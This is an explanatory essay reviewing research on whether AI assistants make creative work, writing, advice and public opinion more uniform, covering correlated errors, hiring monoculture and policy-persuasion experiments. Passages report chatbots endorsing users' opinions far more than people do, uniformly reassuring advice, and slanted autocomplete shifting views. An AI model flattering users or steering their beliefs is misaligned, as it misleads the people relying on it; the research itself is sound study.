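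Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the researchers grouped the studies by task into divergent thinking, idea generation, writing and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where people solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in divergent thinking, where almost any answer counts, as when people list unusual uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer plausible solutions, so the assistant's most frequent suggestions may be harder to avoid. Dolan reports no strong evidence that the effect differed among the other three kinds of task.

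Most of these studies compare people who use AI with people who work alone, but real groups contain both, and partial use can increase variety. Suppose 100 people working alone would all suggest more buses to reduce traffic, while an assistant always suggests a congestion charge. If 50 of them follow the assistant, the group produces two proposals instead of one. If all 100 follow it, the group produces only one again. This can happen because people also favour certain answers. In Parikh's one-word test, students agreed with each other more than the models did when naming a country. The effect of an assistant therefore depends on how varied people's answers were without it and how many people use it.

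### Texts from before and after ChatGPT

Laboratory experiments can show that assistants make work more alike under particular conditions. For *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues collected more than 880,000 texts to see whether writing in general has changed. Most of the texts come from three sources that cover several years. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

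The three sources are 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 community news articles from Patch, a network of local news sites, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. The texts date from January 2018 to November 2024, or a year earlier for Patch. The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated how much the scores varied within each month. This measures one aspect of style and doesn't show whether the stories had similar plots or the articles took similar positions.

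They then checked whether the monthly variance jumped immediately after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and whether the trend in that variance changed.

| | Trend before ChatGPT | Immediate change | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Falling | None detected | Falling faster |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Falling |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling slightly |

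The abstracts had been growing more uniform for years, and after ChatGPT's release they did so nearly three times as fast. Only Patch showed an immediate drop in variety. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, describes this drop without mentioning that it appeared in only one of the three sources. It would be surprising if assistants had made local journalism more uniform within weeks but had no immediate effect on computer scientists, so something else may have changed at Patch around the same time.

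To link the decline more closely to assistants, Sourati and colleagues used software to estimate what share of each month's texts AI had written. They tested whether this share helped to predict later variance when added to the variance in previous months. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the Patch news articles. They suggest that professional editing may protect news articles from some of the effect.

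The Reddit result is weaker than it looks. The selected model predicted each month's variance from the previous 20 months of both series, but there were only 83 months of data, and a model with so many parameters can fit accidental patterns. The researchers interpret the 20 months as a sign that Reddit's users took up assistants gradually, but the model also uses every month in between, so it doesn't show how long the effect takes.

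A before-and-after study can show that writing changed after a certain date by more than its earlier trend would suggest, but it can't rule out other causes that began at about the same time. A forum may have gained new moderators or different members, or a research field may have taken up a fashionable topic with its own stock phrases. Evidence that AI use predicts later changes makes some of these explanations less likely, but a third factor could still cause both the AI use and the changes.

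Even if AI caused a fall in variance, people may not be writing differently. Suppose a forum gets 80 stories a month from its members, and spam accounts start adding 20 machine-written stories of exactly average complexity. The variance in complexity across all 100 stories is then 20 percent lower than before, even though the members write as they always did. Following the same writers over time would help to show whether their writing changed. Comparing them with similar writers who had no access to assistants during the same months would help to show whether AI was the cause.

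The researchers also ran an experiment in which the cause is clear. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to polish texts that people wrote before ChatGPT, including 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the texts and the model. If every score had moved toward the average by the same proportion, each text would have kept 71 to 89 percent of its original distance from the average. But the researchers used the polished versions in full, whereas a person who asks for help can reject changes or restore her own wording.

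Polishing changed the meaning of individual texts very little. In 87 percent of comparisons, the original and the rewritten version scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. This score compares each text with its own original, so it doesn't directly measure how different the writers' ideas were from one another. But it suggests that they kept their own ideas when the assistant only rewrote a finished draft. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, by contrast, the assistant supplied parts of the argument, and the ideas converged as well.

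When writing styles become more alike, texts reveal less about their writers. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that software for guessing writers' personal characteristics became six percentage points less accurate on average after AI rewrote their texts. For example, the link between pronouns and extraversion weakened, though the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism remained. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) worry that polishing could hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as missing function words. They also acknowledge that a common style can protect writers' privacy, make communication easier and reduce prejudice against people who write in nonstandard dialects.

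### Different words for the same ideas

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that assistants make the wording of texts more varied while making the underlying ideas more alike. They tested this by comparing personal statements from before and after ChatGPT, using those of 372,793 applicants to American universities. They conclude that varied wording has become a poorer guide to varied ideas. In an earlier version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, they call the pattern a paradoxical homogenization.

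Olmo 3 Think's stories changed in the same way during training. The pattern is compatible with the finding that polishing leaves meaning intact and makes style more uniform. A text can use a richer vocabulary and still have an ordinary level of complexity. Applicants may also ask an assistant what to write about, not just how to phrase it. But the admissions study is another before-and-after comparison, and the essay questions or the applicants may have changed during the same years.

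There is less evidence about opinions than about style or ideas. In *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds*, Jared Perlo of NBC News describes research by teams from Google and several universities. People who relied heavily on a language model gave answers that differed significantly in meaning from those of people who used it little or not at all. This difference doesn't show that either group became more uniform. If participants chose how much to rely on the model, heavy users may have had different views from the start. To find out whether opinions have converged, researchers would need to ask people what they think, preferably before and after they use an assistant and again when it is no longer available.

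### Does the similarity last?

In Castro and colleagues' model, using an assistant doesn't change people's preferences, so the loss of variety ends as soon as they stop using it. If people remain more alike afterwards, the model is incomplete.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, looked for such an effect in a seven-day experiment with a follow-up after 30 days. Students performed better on creative tasks while using ChatGPT, but the advantage disappeared when they had to work without it. Their work also became more alike, and it remained so after they stopped using ChatGPT.

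In *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, the blogger birolbaskan describes a viral claim, based on this result, that anyone who had recently used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming might have suffered permanent harm. That claim is exaggerated, because a follow-up after 30 days can't establish that any harm is permanent.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect in studies that gave people new tasks after they had worked with AI. There were only a few such studies, so the researchers call the evidence preliminary. They compare the effect to fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different. Examples from any source can cause fixation, including a teacher or a textbook, but assistants may be unusual in how many people see similar examples at once.

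Padmakumar and He found no such influence on what writers typed themselves, but their participants used the models for single essays rather than over several days, and they noted that repeated use might have different effects. Lasting similarity could also arise because everyone in a group learns the same good ideas from ChatGPT and may use them again a week later. An experiment could test this by giving another group equally good ideas from a single human source and checking whether its members remain as similar to one another as those in the ChatGPT group.

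Similarity might also last because assistants learn from text that earlier assistants helped to write. Castro and colleagues simulated this by training each new assistant on the outputs of the previous round. An assistant trained on less varied work gives less weight to unusual requests. People with unusual preferences must then explain more to get the same result, and some decide it isn't worth the effort. In the simulations, some outputs clustered around a few alternatives rather than a single average, which slowed the loss of variety.

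How similar outputs become depends on the people with the most unusual preferences. If everyone has to use the assistant and preferences lie within fixed limits, all outputs eventually become identical. If there is always someone with a more unusual preference, outputs never become identical in a finite number of rounds, although their variance can still shrink toward zero. When people can work without the assistant, the variance never falls below some positive level. In simulations with this option, variety rose and fell in cycles because people with unusual preferences stopped using the assistant, and their work made the next assistant's training data more diverse.

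Developers don't have to train each new model only on the latest outputs. Castro and colleagues cite research by Gerstgrasser and others, whose models avoided collapse when generated text was added to the original human data instead of replacing it. Castro and colleagues' own simulations also preserved more variety when every round of training included some human work, especially work that reflected unusual preferences.

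## When is it harmful that everyone gets the same advice?

Shared advice can be harmful when people who follow it get in each other's way, or when a mistake in it reaches all of them at once. But it is often harmless. If a million smokers are all told to quit, none of them would gain from different advice.

### The same error rate, a different risk

Advice that is wrong 10 percent of the time misleads an average of ten people in a hundred, whether they have separate advisers or share one, but the number varies more when they share one. If separate advisers err independently, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. With a shared adviser it is 30, because either everyone is misled or no one is. Scoring answers one at a time would show 90 percent accuracy in both cases.

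Whether the wider spread matters depends on whether a bad answer does more harm when many other people get one too. If every bad answer costs its recipient $100 and affects nobody else, the expected loss is $1,000 whether people share an adviser or not. But suppose the advice is about which wild mushrooms are safe to eat, and the local hospital has 20 beds. With separate advisers, the chance that more than 20 people fall ill is less than one in a thousand, while with a shared adviser there is a one in ten chance that all 100 fall ill and 80 go without a bed.

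Sharing an adviser can also reduce risk. Suppose a hundred engineers each need the same formula for their part of a bridge, which collapses if any part is wrong. If each adviser is right nine times in ten, all hundred engineers get the right formula nine times in ten with a shared adviser, but only about three times in 100,000 with independent advisers. Sharing increases risk when a hundred laboratories are looking for one vaccine and only one needs to succeed. A shared adviser puts all of them on the wrong track one time in ten, which would practically never happen with independent advisers.

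Errors don't have to coincide perfectly to cause trouble. If any two people's chances of getting bad advice have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation for n people is

√(n · 0.1 · 0.9 · (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If each of a million people has a 10% chance of getting wrong advice and their advisers err independently, the number who get wrong advice has a standard deviation of 300. With a correlation of only 0.1 between errors, the standard deviation is about 95,000, because shared errors don't cancel in a large group as independent errors mostly do.

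Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two advisers are each wrong 10 percent of the time, both will be wrong 1 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but 10 percent of the time when they always err together. Since different companies' assistants often give the same answers, asking a second one may be a weaker check than it seems.

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) applies this reasoning to conventional prediction software for cereal farms in Morocco. Each farm follows one model's recommendation, and the total cost includes a penalty that grows with the square of the farms' combined error, as damage might if many farms over-fertilized at once. Moving some farms from the most accurate model to the two next best, while letting the average prediction loss rise by at most 10 percent, cut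 the modelled cost by 11 to 42 percent, depending on the crop. The saving fell to 1–16 percent when Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the models' shared errors, and it practically disappeared at 0.95. Belgaid chose the penalty and the correlations for illustration, so the percentages don't estimate any real damage. Without the penalty, spreading farms across models only gives some of them worse recommendations.

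### Two firms and one ranking

Shared advice can leave people worse off even when it is more accurate than what they had before. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a shared, somewhat more accurate ranking from an algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

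Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 points to either firm. In one version of the model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor. If this factor is 0.5 for the private rankings and 0.46 for the shared one, a private ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60 percent of the time. The table shows the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

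| | Other firm uses its private ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains by using the shared ranking whatever the other firm does. It gets 6.38 points instead of 6.21 if the other firm uses its private ranking, and 6.18 instead of 6.14 if the other firm uses the shared one. Both firms therefore adopt the shared ranking and get 6.18 points each, less than the 6.21 they would have got if both had kept their private rankings.

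The loss comes from the second hire. With the shared ranking, the firm that hires first gets 7.36 points instead of 7.14, but the second firm gets 5.00 instead of 5.27 because it must take the next name on the same list. With its own ranking, the second firm could have hired someone whom the first had underrated. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires her.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, however accurate two firms' private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will adopt even though together they would do better with their private ones. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list. Second, a firm hiring second must do better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. They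 compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

The loss in the worked example is only half a percent, and the trap exists only when the shared ranking's factor is between roughly 0.45 and 0.47. At 0.44, the shared ranking is accurate enough that both firms gain from using it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one, the firms lose about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The outcome also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

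### How much can the firms lose?

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that at equilibrium, when no firm can gain by changing its own source of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best possible total. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of private and shared rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg. Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

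The proof starts with the candidate each firm would hire in the best possible arrangement. At equilibrium, an earlier firm may already have hired her, in which case her value is part of the equilibrium total. If she is still available, the firm could do at least as well on average as hiring her by switching to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. No firm can gain by switching at equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much. The candidates already hired are therefore worth no more in total than the equilibrium total, and the same is true of those still available. The best possible total is the sum of these two groups' values, so it is at most twice the equilibrium total.

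A factor of 2 still allows half the value to be lost, although the researchers call this answer reassuring. They construct a case close to this limit, in which many firms can choose between two shared rankings. One always puts the best candidate first but is useless for ranking the others, while the other places the two best candidates somewhere among those who will get hired. Each firm hopes to hire first, so it uses the ranking that identifies the best candidate. As a result, the second-best candidate, who is worth almost as much, probably gets no offer.

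The limit also requires that no candidate has negative value and that, roughly, rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings can violate the second requirement without restriction, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The result also concerns equilibria, so it assumes that firms would notice if another source served them better. People who consult an assistant about a career or an investment may never find out whether another source would have served them better.

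Firms also don't have to follow a shared ranking mechanically. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) show that total welfare can rise greatly when firms account for one another's behaviour instead of pursuing the algorithm's top choice.

### Which objections hold up?

Hedden and Raghavan doubt most of the case against monoculture, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper. The most prominent objection is that monoculture shuts people out, because a candidate the shared algorithm ranks badly will do badly everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even if every firm uses a different algorithm, a candidate they all rank second can miss out, because each firm may hire its own favourite. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings,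 each candidate has a one-in-three chance of going without a job under either system.

That reply works for jobs, but much of the advice people want from assistants isn't about a fixed number of places. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells people with irregular incomes that they don't qualify for a tax credit. When those people don't claim the credit, nobody else gets it instead. If other assistants make the same mistake, asking a second one won't reveal it.

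Another objection is that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game. Hedden and Raghavan answer that when firms use different algorithms, a candidate can still pick one firm and game its algorithm. If the firms shared an average of many algorithms, candidates might gain more by improving their real qualifications than by gaming any one algorithm.

They take the loss of information more seriously. They simulated a job market with 1,000 candidates, in which firms with separate noisy estimates of each candidate hired better people than firms that shared one equally noisy estimate. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. So sharing advice can improve decisions if the advice combines many independent judgments. But somebody has to collect those judgments first, which may defeat the purpose if they come from the hundreds of hiring managers the algorithm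 was supposed to replace.

The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that it reduces exploration. Imagine two treatments for back pain, where everyone chooses the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment fails its first few users, people stop trying it, and its record never recovers. Suppose this happens 20 percent of the time in a group that shares its records. With five groups that keep separate records, the chance that all five abandon the better treatment is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. Hedden and Raghavan prove more generally that, over a long enough period, people who pool their information and always choose what looks best are more likely to misidentify the better option than people in separate groups.

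The paper also gives reasons why this may matter less in practice. Many online platforms deliberately show some options that don't look best, and users explore without meaning to when their tastes differ or they ignore recommendations. Hiring forces some exploration, since firms can't all employ the same person. But even in a simulation of repeated hiring, separate information produced better results than a shared source of equal quality. Again, sharing all the separate information led to the best hires. The paper relies on theory and simulation, mostly about hiring, so it weakens several arguments for harm without showing that shared advice is safe.

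### The same comfort for every problem

Assistants can share an approach to giving advice even when their recommendations differ. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI replies to 1,280 personal situations described on Reddit. Reddit users had rated the human replies highly, and the AI replies came from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

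The researchers used another language model to sort replies into five types. A Healer comforts people and helps them make their own decisions, while a Stoic challenges them constructively. A Technician gives neutral, practical help. An Enabler comforts people without helping them face the facts, and a Doomer is harsh without offering a way forward. The model labelled 46 percent of the human replies as Healer, and between 91 and nearly 100 percent of the replies from each of the three assistants. The effective number of types was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the assistants. When a different model did the sorting, the size of the gap changed but not its direction.

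Comforting one person takes nothing from another, so any harm here would come from assistants making the same error with many users, by reassuring all those who need to hear that they are wrong. The assistants' uniformity doesn't prove that they make this error. Reddit users may reward replies that are entertaining or cruel, so the mix of human replies there isn't necessarily the right one.

Training a model to imitate people restored the variety but made the advice worse. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned an Olmo 3 assistant on human replies in three ways, and each version used the five types about as evenly as people did. But where a human had challenged someone constructively, 57 to 68 percent of the versions' replies were Doomer replies. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each version's replies above the original assistant's about a quarter of the time.

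Their most successful method first trained the assistant on model-written replies that matched the human approach, then used reinforcement learning to improve quality. In a second study, 159 raters ranked this version above the original in 56 percent of cases when judging what would help in the longer term, and in 49.5 percent when judging what the person would want right away. An ordinary comparison of two responses would therefore probably have missed the improvement. The raters also saw slightly more potential for harm in the new version. They were judging other people's problems, and nobody measured what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

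### Can models avoid each other's choices?

A favourite answer would do less damage if models could avoid it when the situation called for variety. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 301 people and 16 language models. The players had to name something in each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were told they would be rewarded for matching another player, and others were told they would be rewarded for giving a different answer. People played with other people for a bonus of one dollar, and models played with other models for no payment. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

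| | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of the same model agreed less than half as often when they had a reason to differ, but they still agreed far more often than people did. The models' agreement rate of 27 percent is roughly what random choice among four answers would produce, while people's rate of 4 percent corresponds to random choice among about 25. Rates for individual models ranged from 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

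The models' written reasoning often contained the right strategy, which was to choose something obscure, but this doesn't help if another copy chooses the same obscure answer. Telling the models to list many valid answers and pick one at random reduced agreement, as did sampling their answers more randomly. Models that reasoned before answering also agreed less often. The researchers collected the answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

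An ordinary request to an assistant contains no information about other users, so the 58 percent agreement without an incentive is probably closer to everyday use than the 27 percent. The table also shows the advantage of similarity. If two friends lost each other in a strange city and each asked an assistant where to meet, they would be more likely to end up in the same place than if they had guessed.

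### A simulated freight market

Ballestero and colleagues' players chose once, but people in a market can react to crowding. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 companies that each needed to send a load by truck every day for 30 days. For each load, a language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google ranked its top three of 20 trucking firms, and the load went to the first one with room. Firms raised their prices when they had to turn loads away, and they collected ratings from completed deliveries.

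On the first day, the three most popular firms together received an average of 79 percent of first choices. In one version of the market, the models sent up to 38 of the 50 requests to a single firm. All three companies' models most often chose the same cheap and reliable firm, which couldn't carry that much freight. Within about a week, the top three firms' share settled at around 42 percent, compared with 18 percent if the choices had been random.

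Two rules of the market reduced the crowding. Full firms rejected loads, which then went to less popular firms, including some that had no ratings yet. Rising prices also drove customers away from the favourite. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, demand took longer to spread out but ended up about as dispersed, so the capacity limits seem to have mattered more. This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit and halved customers' net benefit.

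Showing how much room each firm had left worked much better, just as it helps hikers to know how full each trail is. It lowered the top three firms' share from 46 to 29 percent and more than doubled the customers' net benefit. Fewer loads went undelivered, so this gain was not just a transfer from the trucking firms. Dividing the customers among the three companies' models lowered the share only to 41 percent, a drop that could be due to chance with so few simulations.

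The researchers also gave all 50 customers the same scoring formula. When every customer could see all 20 firms, only 23 percent of loads got a truck, compared with about 90 percent when language models made the choices. The models had a common favourite, but they received different instructions, such as to prioritize cost or reliability. Their lower-ranked choices varied enough for most loads to be delivered. A real market might do better or worse, since the researchers invented the rules of this one and a firm's reliability had no effect on whether loads arrived.

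### Has this harmed real users?

None of these studies observed real users of an assistant being harmed because other people had received the same advice. Kumar and colleagues started from real problems but didn't follow the people who had them. Ballestero and colleagues studied models, which faced no real losses, and the customers in Ezaki and colleagues' study weren't real.

There is more evidence about older kinds of algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan recount a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil, in which one employer after another rejected a man named Kyle Behm. He later learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Since the number of jobs is fixed, somebody else may have been hired instead, but that doesn't make the repeated rejections fair to Behm. Ezaki and colleagues report that Bommasani and others have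 also documented independently deployed systems giving the same people the same outcomes.

The closest evidence about generative AI may come from finance. Ballestero and colleagues cite field research by Cao and others, which found that access to generative AI led to algorithmic monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. They cite it as evidence that monoculture emerged, not that traders lost money because of it.

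### Conditions for harm

When resources are scarce, giving everyone the same advice can be harmful if it leaves something valuable unused. If an assistant sends every student to the same ten scholarships, those ten will still be awarded, but others may go unclaimed, and hundreds of students will write applications with almost no chance of success.

Congestion occurs whenever each additional person makes an option worse for the others, even if the number of places isn't fixed. Prices, queues and visible counts can limit the damage if people have time to react. They help much less when everyone acts at once, for example when a million savers read the same warning and try to withdraw their money on the same morning.

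Correlated errors are worse than independent ones when losses grow faster than the number of people who make the mistake, as with the 20 hospital beds, or when people depend on second opinions. If an assistant gives a million people the same bad pancake recipe, the harm is no greater than if each of them had found a different bad recipe.

When everyone gets the same advice, fewer alternatives are tried. This mainly harms people who need advice on the same question later, and only if they could have learned from others' experience. The question about income inequality meets this condition. If every state raised its minimum wage on an assistant's advice and none expanded job training instead, their governments might learn how well raising the minimum wage worked, but they would have no evidence about expanding job training.

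## Do assistants move public belief in a common direction?

In an experiment with six widely used assistants, conversations about policy moved people's views in partly predictable directions, and it made little difference which company's model they talked to. This is direct evidence that ordinary assistants can cause a common shift. But each person had only one conversation, so the experiment falls far short of showing that assistants change a country's opinions.

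An assistant that changes minds causes a common shift only if it pushes most users in the same direction. In some persuasion experiments, researchers told a model to persuade people or chose which position it would take. In others, they planted a slant in a writing tool. These experiments show how much influence a model can have, but the researchers supplied the direction. Only the few experiments that left the model as its developer had trained it can show whether ordinary training produces a common direction.

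### Models with an assigned position

Models can be very persuasive when someone gives them a side to argue. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbots, describes work by Schoenegger and others in which chatbots often changed more minds on political issues than professional human debaters who had an incentive to win. They did so by producing large amounts of evidence, reasoning and factual claims.

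*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 304 people in the United States judged factual claims and matters of opinion, read an AI response, and judged again. The researchers varied how many facts, statistics and sources a response contained and how confident it sounded. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved people toward the AI's position, but led fewer of them to switch sides.

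Raters may like detailed, well-supported answers for good reasons. If so, a developer who trains an assistant to give such answers could make it more persuasive without intending to. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, since they didn't compare models before and after tuning. Their design also couldn't produce a common shift in opinion, because in the opinion task the AI was equally likely to support or oppose the participant's existing view.

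### Writing tools with a planted slant

A writing assistant can also influence people who aren't looking for anyone's opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue one side. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant affected what people wrote, and it also affected the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

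*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, each about 24 words long, and could accept them by pressing Tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

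People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a 1-to-5 scale than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole difference. About 30 percent of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes also differed from the control group's. That comparison isn't strictly random, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. But people who reject every suggestion probably disagree with them more than others do, which would tend to hide an effect.

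In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance so they could measure how far each person's views moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the AI's suggestions leaned liberal on some and conservative on others. People's views moved toward the position in the suggestions they saw, while the control group's views didn't change. Neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the effect.

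Roughly three-quarters of the people given AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. If raters judge slanted text the same way, they have no reason to mark it down, and a reward model trained on their choices will not learn to avoid it.

The experiments don't show why writing changes attitudes. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a related account, in which suggestions arrive while a writer is still forming her ideas and draw her attention to one way of framing the issue. When she rewrites a suggestion in her own style, she combines that framing with her own experiences and reasoning. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, and its implications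 are strongest for tools that offer opinionated suggestions.

In all of these experiments with slanted suggestions, the researchers created the slant. Whether an assistant has the same effect in ordinary use depends on whether its training gave it a slant.

### Six ordinary assistants and 65 proposals

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested models without telling them to persuade anyone. They randomly assigned each of 4,088 people in the United States to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. They also assigned each person one of 12 topics, such as taxes, voting rules, energy or how chatbots should behave. The topics covered 65 policy proposals.

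Participants rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10, talked with the model, and rated them again. Three-quarters discussed the topic, and the control group talked about travel. In the policy conversations, the model's only standing instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. An editable opening message asked it to be a discussion partner. On average, these conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

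About 44 percent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. A typical answer moved by 0.94 points on the general political proposals and 1.30 points on those about chatbots. These numbers count movement up and movement down alike, so they don't measure a common shift. Hewitt and colleagues consider the changes modest compared with those found by Hackenburg and others, who did tell models to persuade.

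The evidence for a common shift comes from the average change on each proposal. The researchers chose proposals that citizens had discussed with one another years earlier in events called deliberative polls. Proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. Chance alone would produce a relationship this strong about 2 percent of the time for the general political proposals and 1 percent of the time for those about chatbots. The control group showed no clear relationship for either set. If individual changes had cancelled out, the averages would have been random noise, unrelated to the earlier poll results.

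The six models had very similar effects. The researchers tested for differences between models on each of the 12 topics and found one only on emissions targets (p = 0.01). This is weak evidence that the models differ on that topic, because 12 independent tests would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about 11 percent of the time.

The similarity between models is less certain than it sounds, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would fit the average changes, a comparison of two models on one proposal would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.9 points, which is large for this experiment. The data therefore rule out large differences between models better than small ones. However, Hewitt and colleagues cite research by Röttger and others in which different models' political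 biases were highly correlated.

Similar effects across models also don't show what caused them. The models may have learned the same arguments from the same public text, or the arguments on one side of a proposal may be better. Tuning on human preferences could also have pushed the models in one direction. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers would need to compare people's beliefs after conversations with untuned and tuned versions of the same model. Padmakumar and He compared a base model with a tuned one, but they measured writing rather than opinions.

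### Could the ratings have revealed this?

After the conversation, participants rated the model's responses from 1 to 5 for how accurate, compelling and enjoyable they were. These ratings did differ between models. DeepSeek's responses scored highly on all three qualities, while GPT-5's scored significantly lower than other models' on most of them.

A developer who chose between these models by their ratings would choose DeepSeek over GPT-5, although the two moved opinions in much the same way. Even large differences in how people experienced the conversations, including how compelling they found them, came with little difference in the effect on their beliefs.

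Ratings varied a lot between the models while influence barely did, so the experiment can't show whether ratings would track influence if it varied more. People might still rate a strongly slanted model differently from a neutral one.

The ratings also differ from preference data because each participant judged a whole conversation with one model and never saw what another would have written. A labeler who compares two answers side by side might notice that one is more one-sided and choose the other for that reason, but she couldn't tell how much either answer would change the average reader's opinion.

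Other research suggests that people may sometimes give high ratings to influence they would not want. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and others in which users rated some conversations above ordinary helpful ones even though they had a moderate or high potential to lead users toward false beliefs or actions that conflict with their own values. Ghosh and colleagues also report, citing Cheng and others, that chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50 percent more than other people do, and that users prefer and trust the more agreeable models. An assistant that agrees with everyone reinforces opposite beliefs in different users, so its agreement need not move public belief in a common direction.

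### More support, but not more agreement

Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polls for comparison because they wanted a standard for good influence that didn't depend on anyone's politics. In such a poll, organizers first survey a random, representative group. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and give their opinions again. People who disagree about the minimum wage might still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. The researchers treat the match between the polls and the models as initial evidence that the models' influence was broadly beneficial.

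The match covers only the direction of change. A one-sided argument can lead people to the same conclusion as a fair discussion, so reaching it doesn't prove the process was fair. The polls have weaknesses too, since someone has to choose the briefing materials. And a model might move people away from a poll's result because it gives them better information. For reasons like these, Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to use the comparison as a training target.

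The models also affected disagreement differently from the polls. Deliberation in the polls had lowered the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 points. After conversations with models, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the general political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. This rise is only weak evidence of an effect, because it wasn't significantly larger than the change in the control group. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls, but changed by only 0.03 with the models, which could easily be chance.

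Average opinions on some proposals moved in a common direction without people becoming more alike. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with users more readily than a person from the other party would, though they didn't test this. For example, a model could give most people a new reason to support a proposal while telling its firmest opponents that their worries are justified. Average support would rise, but the most extreme opinions would remain. Someone who checked only whether opinions had become more alike would miss this shift.

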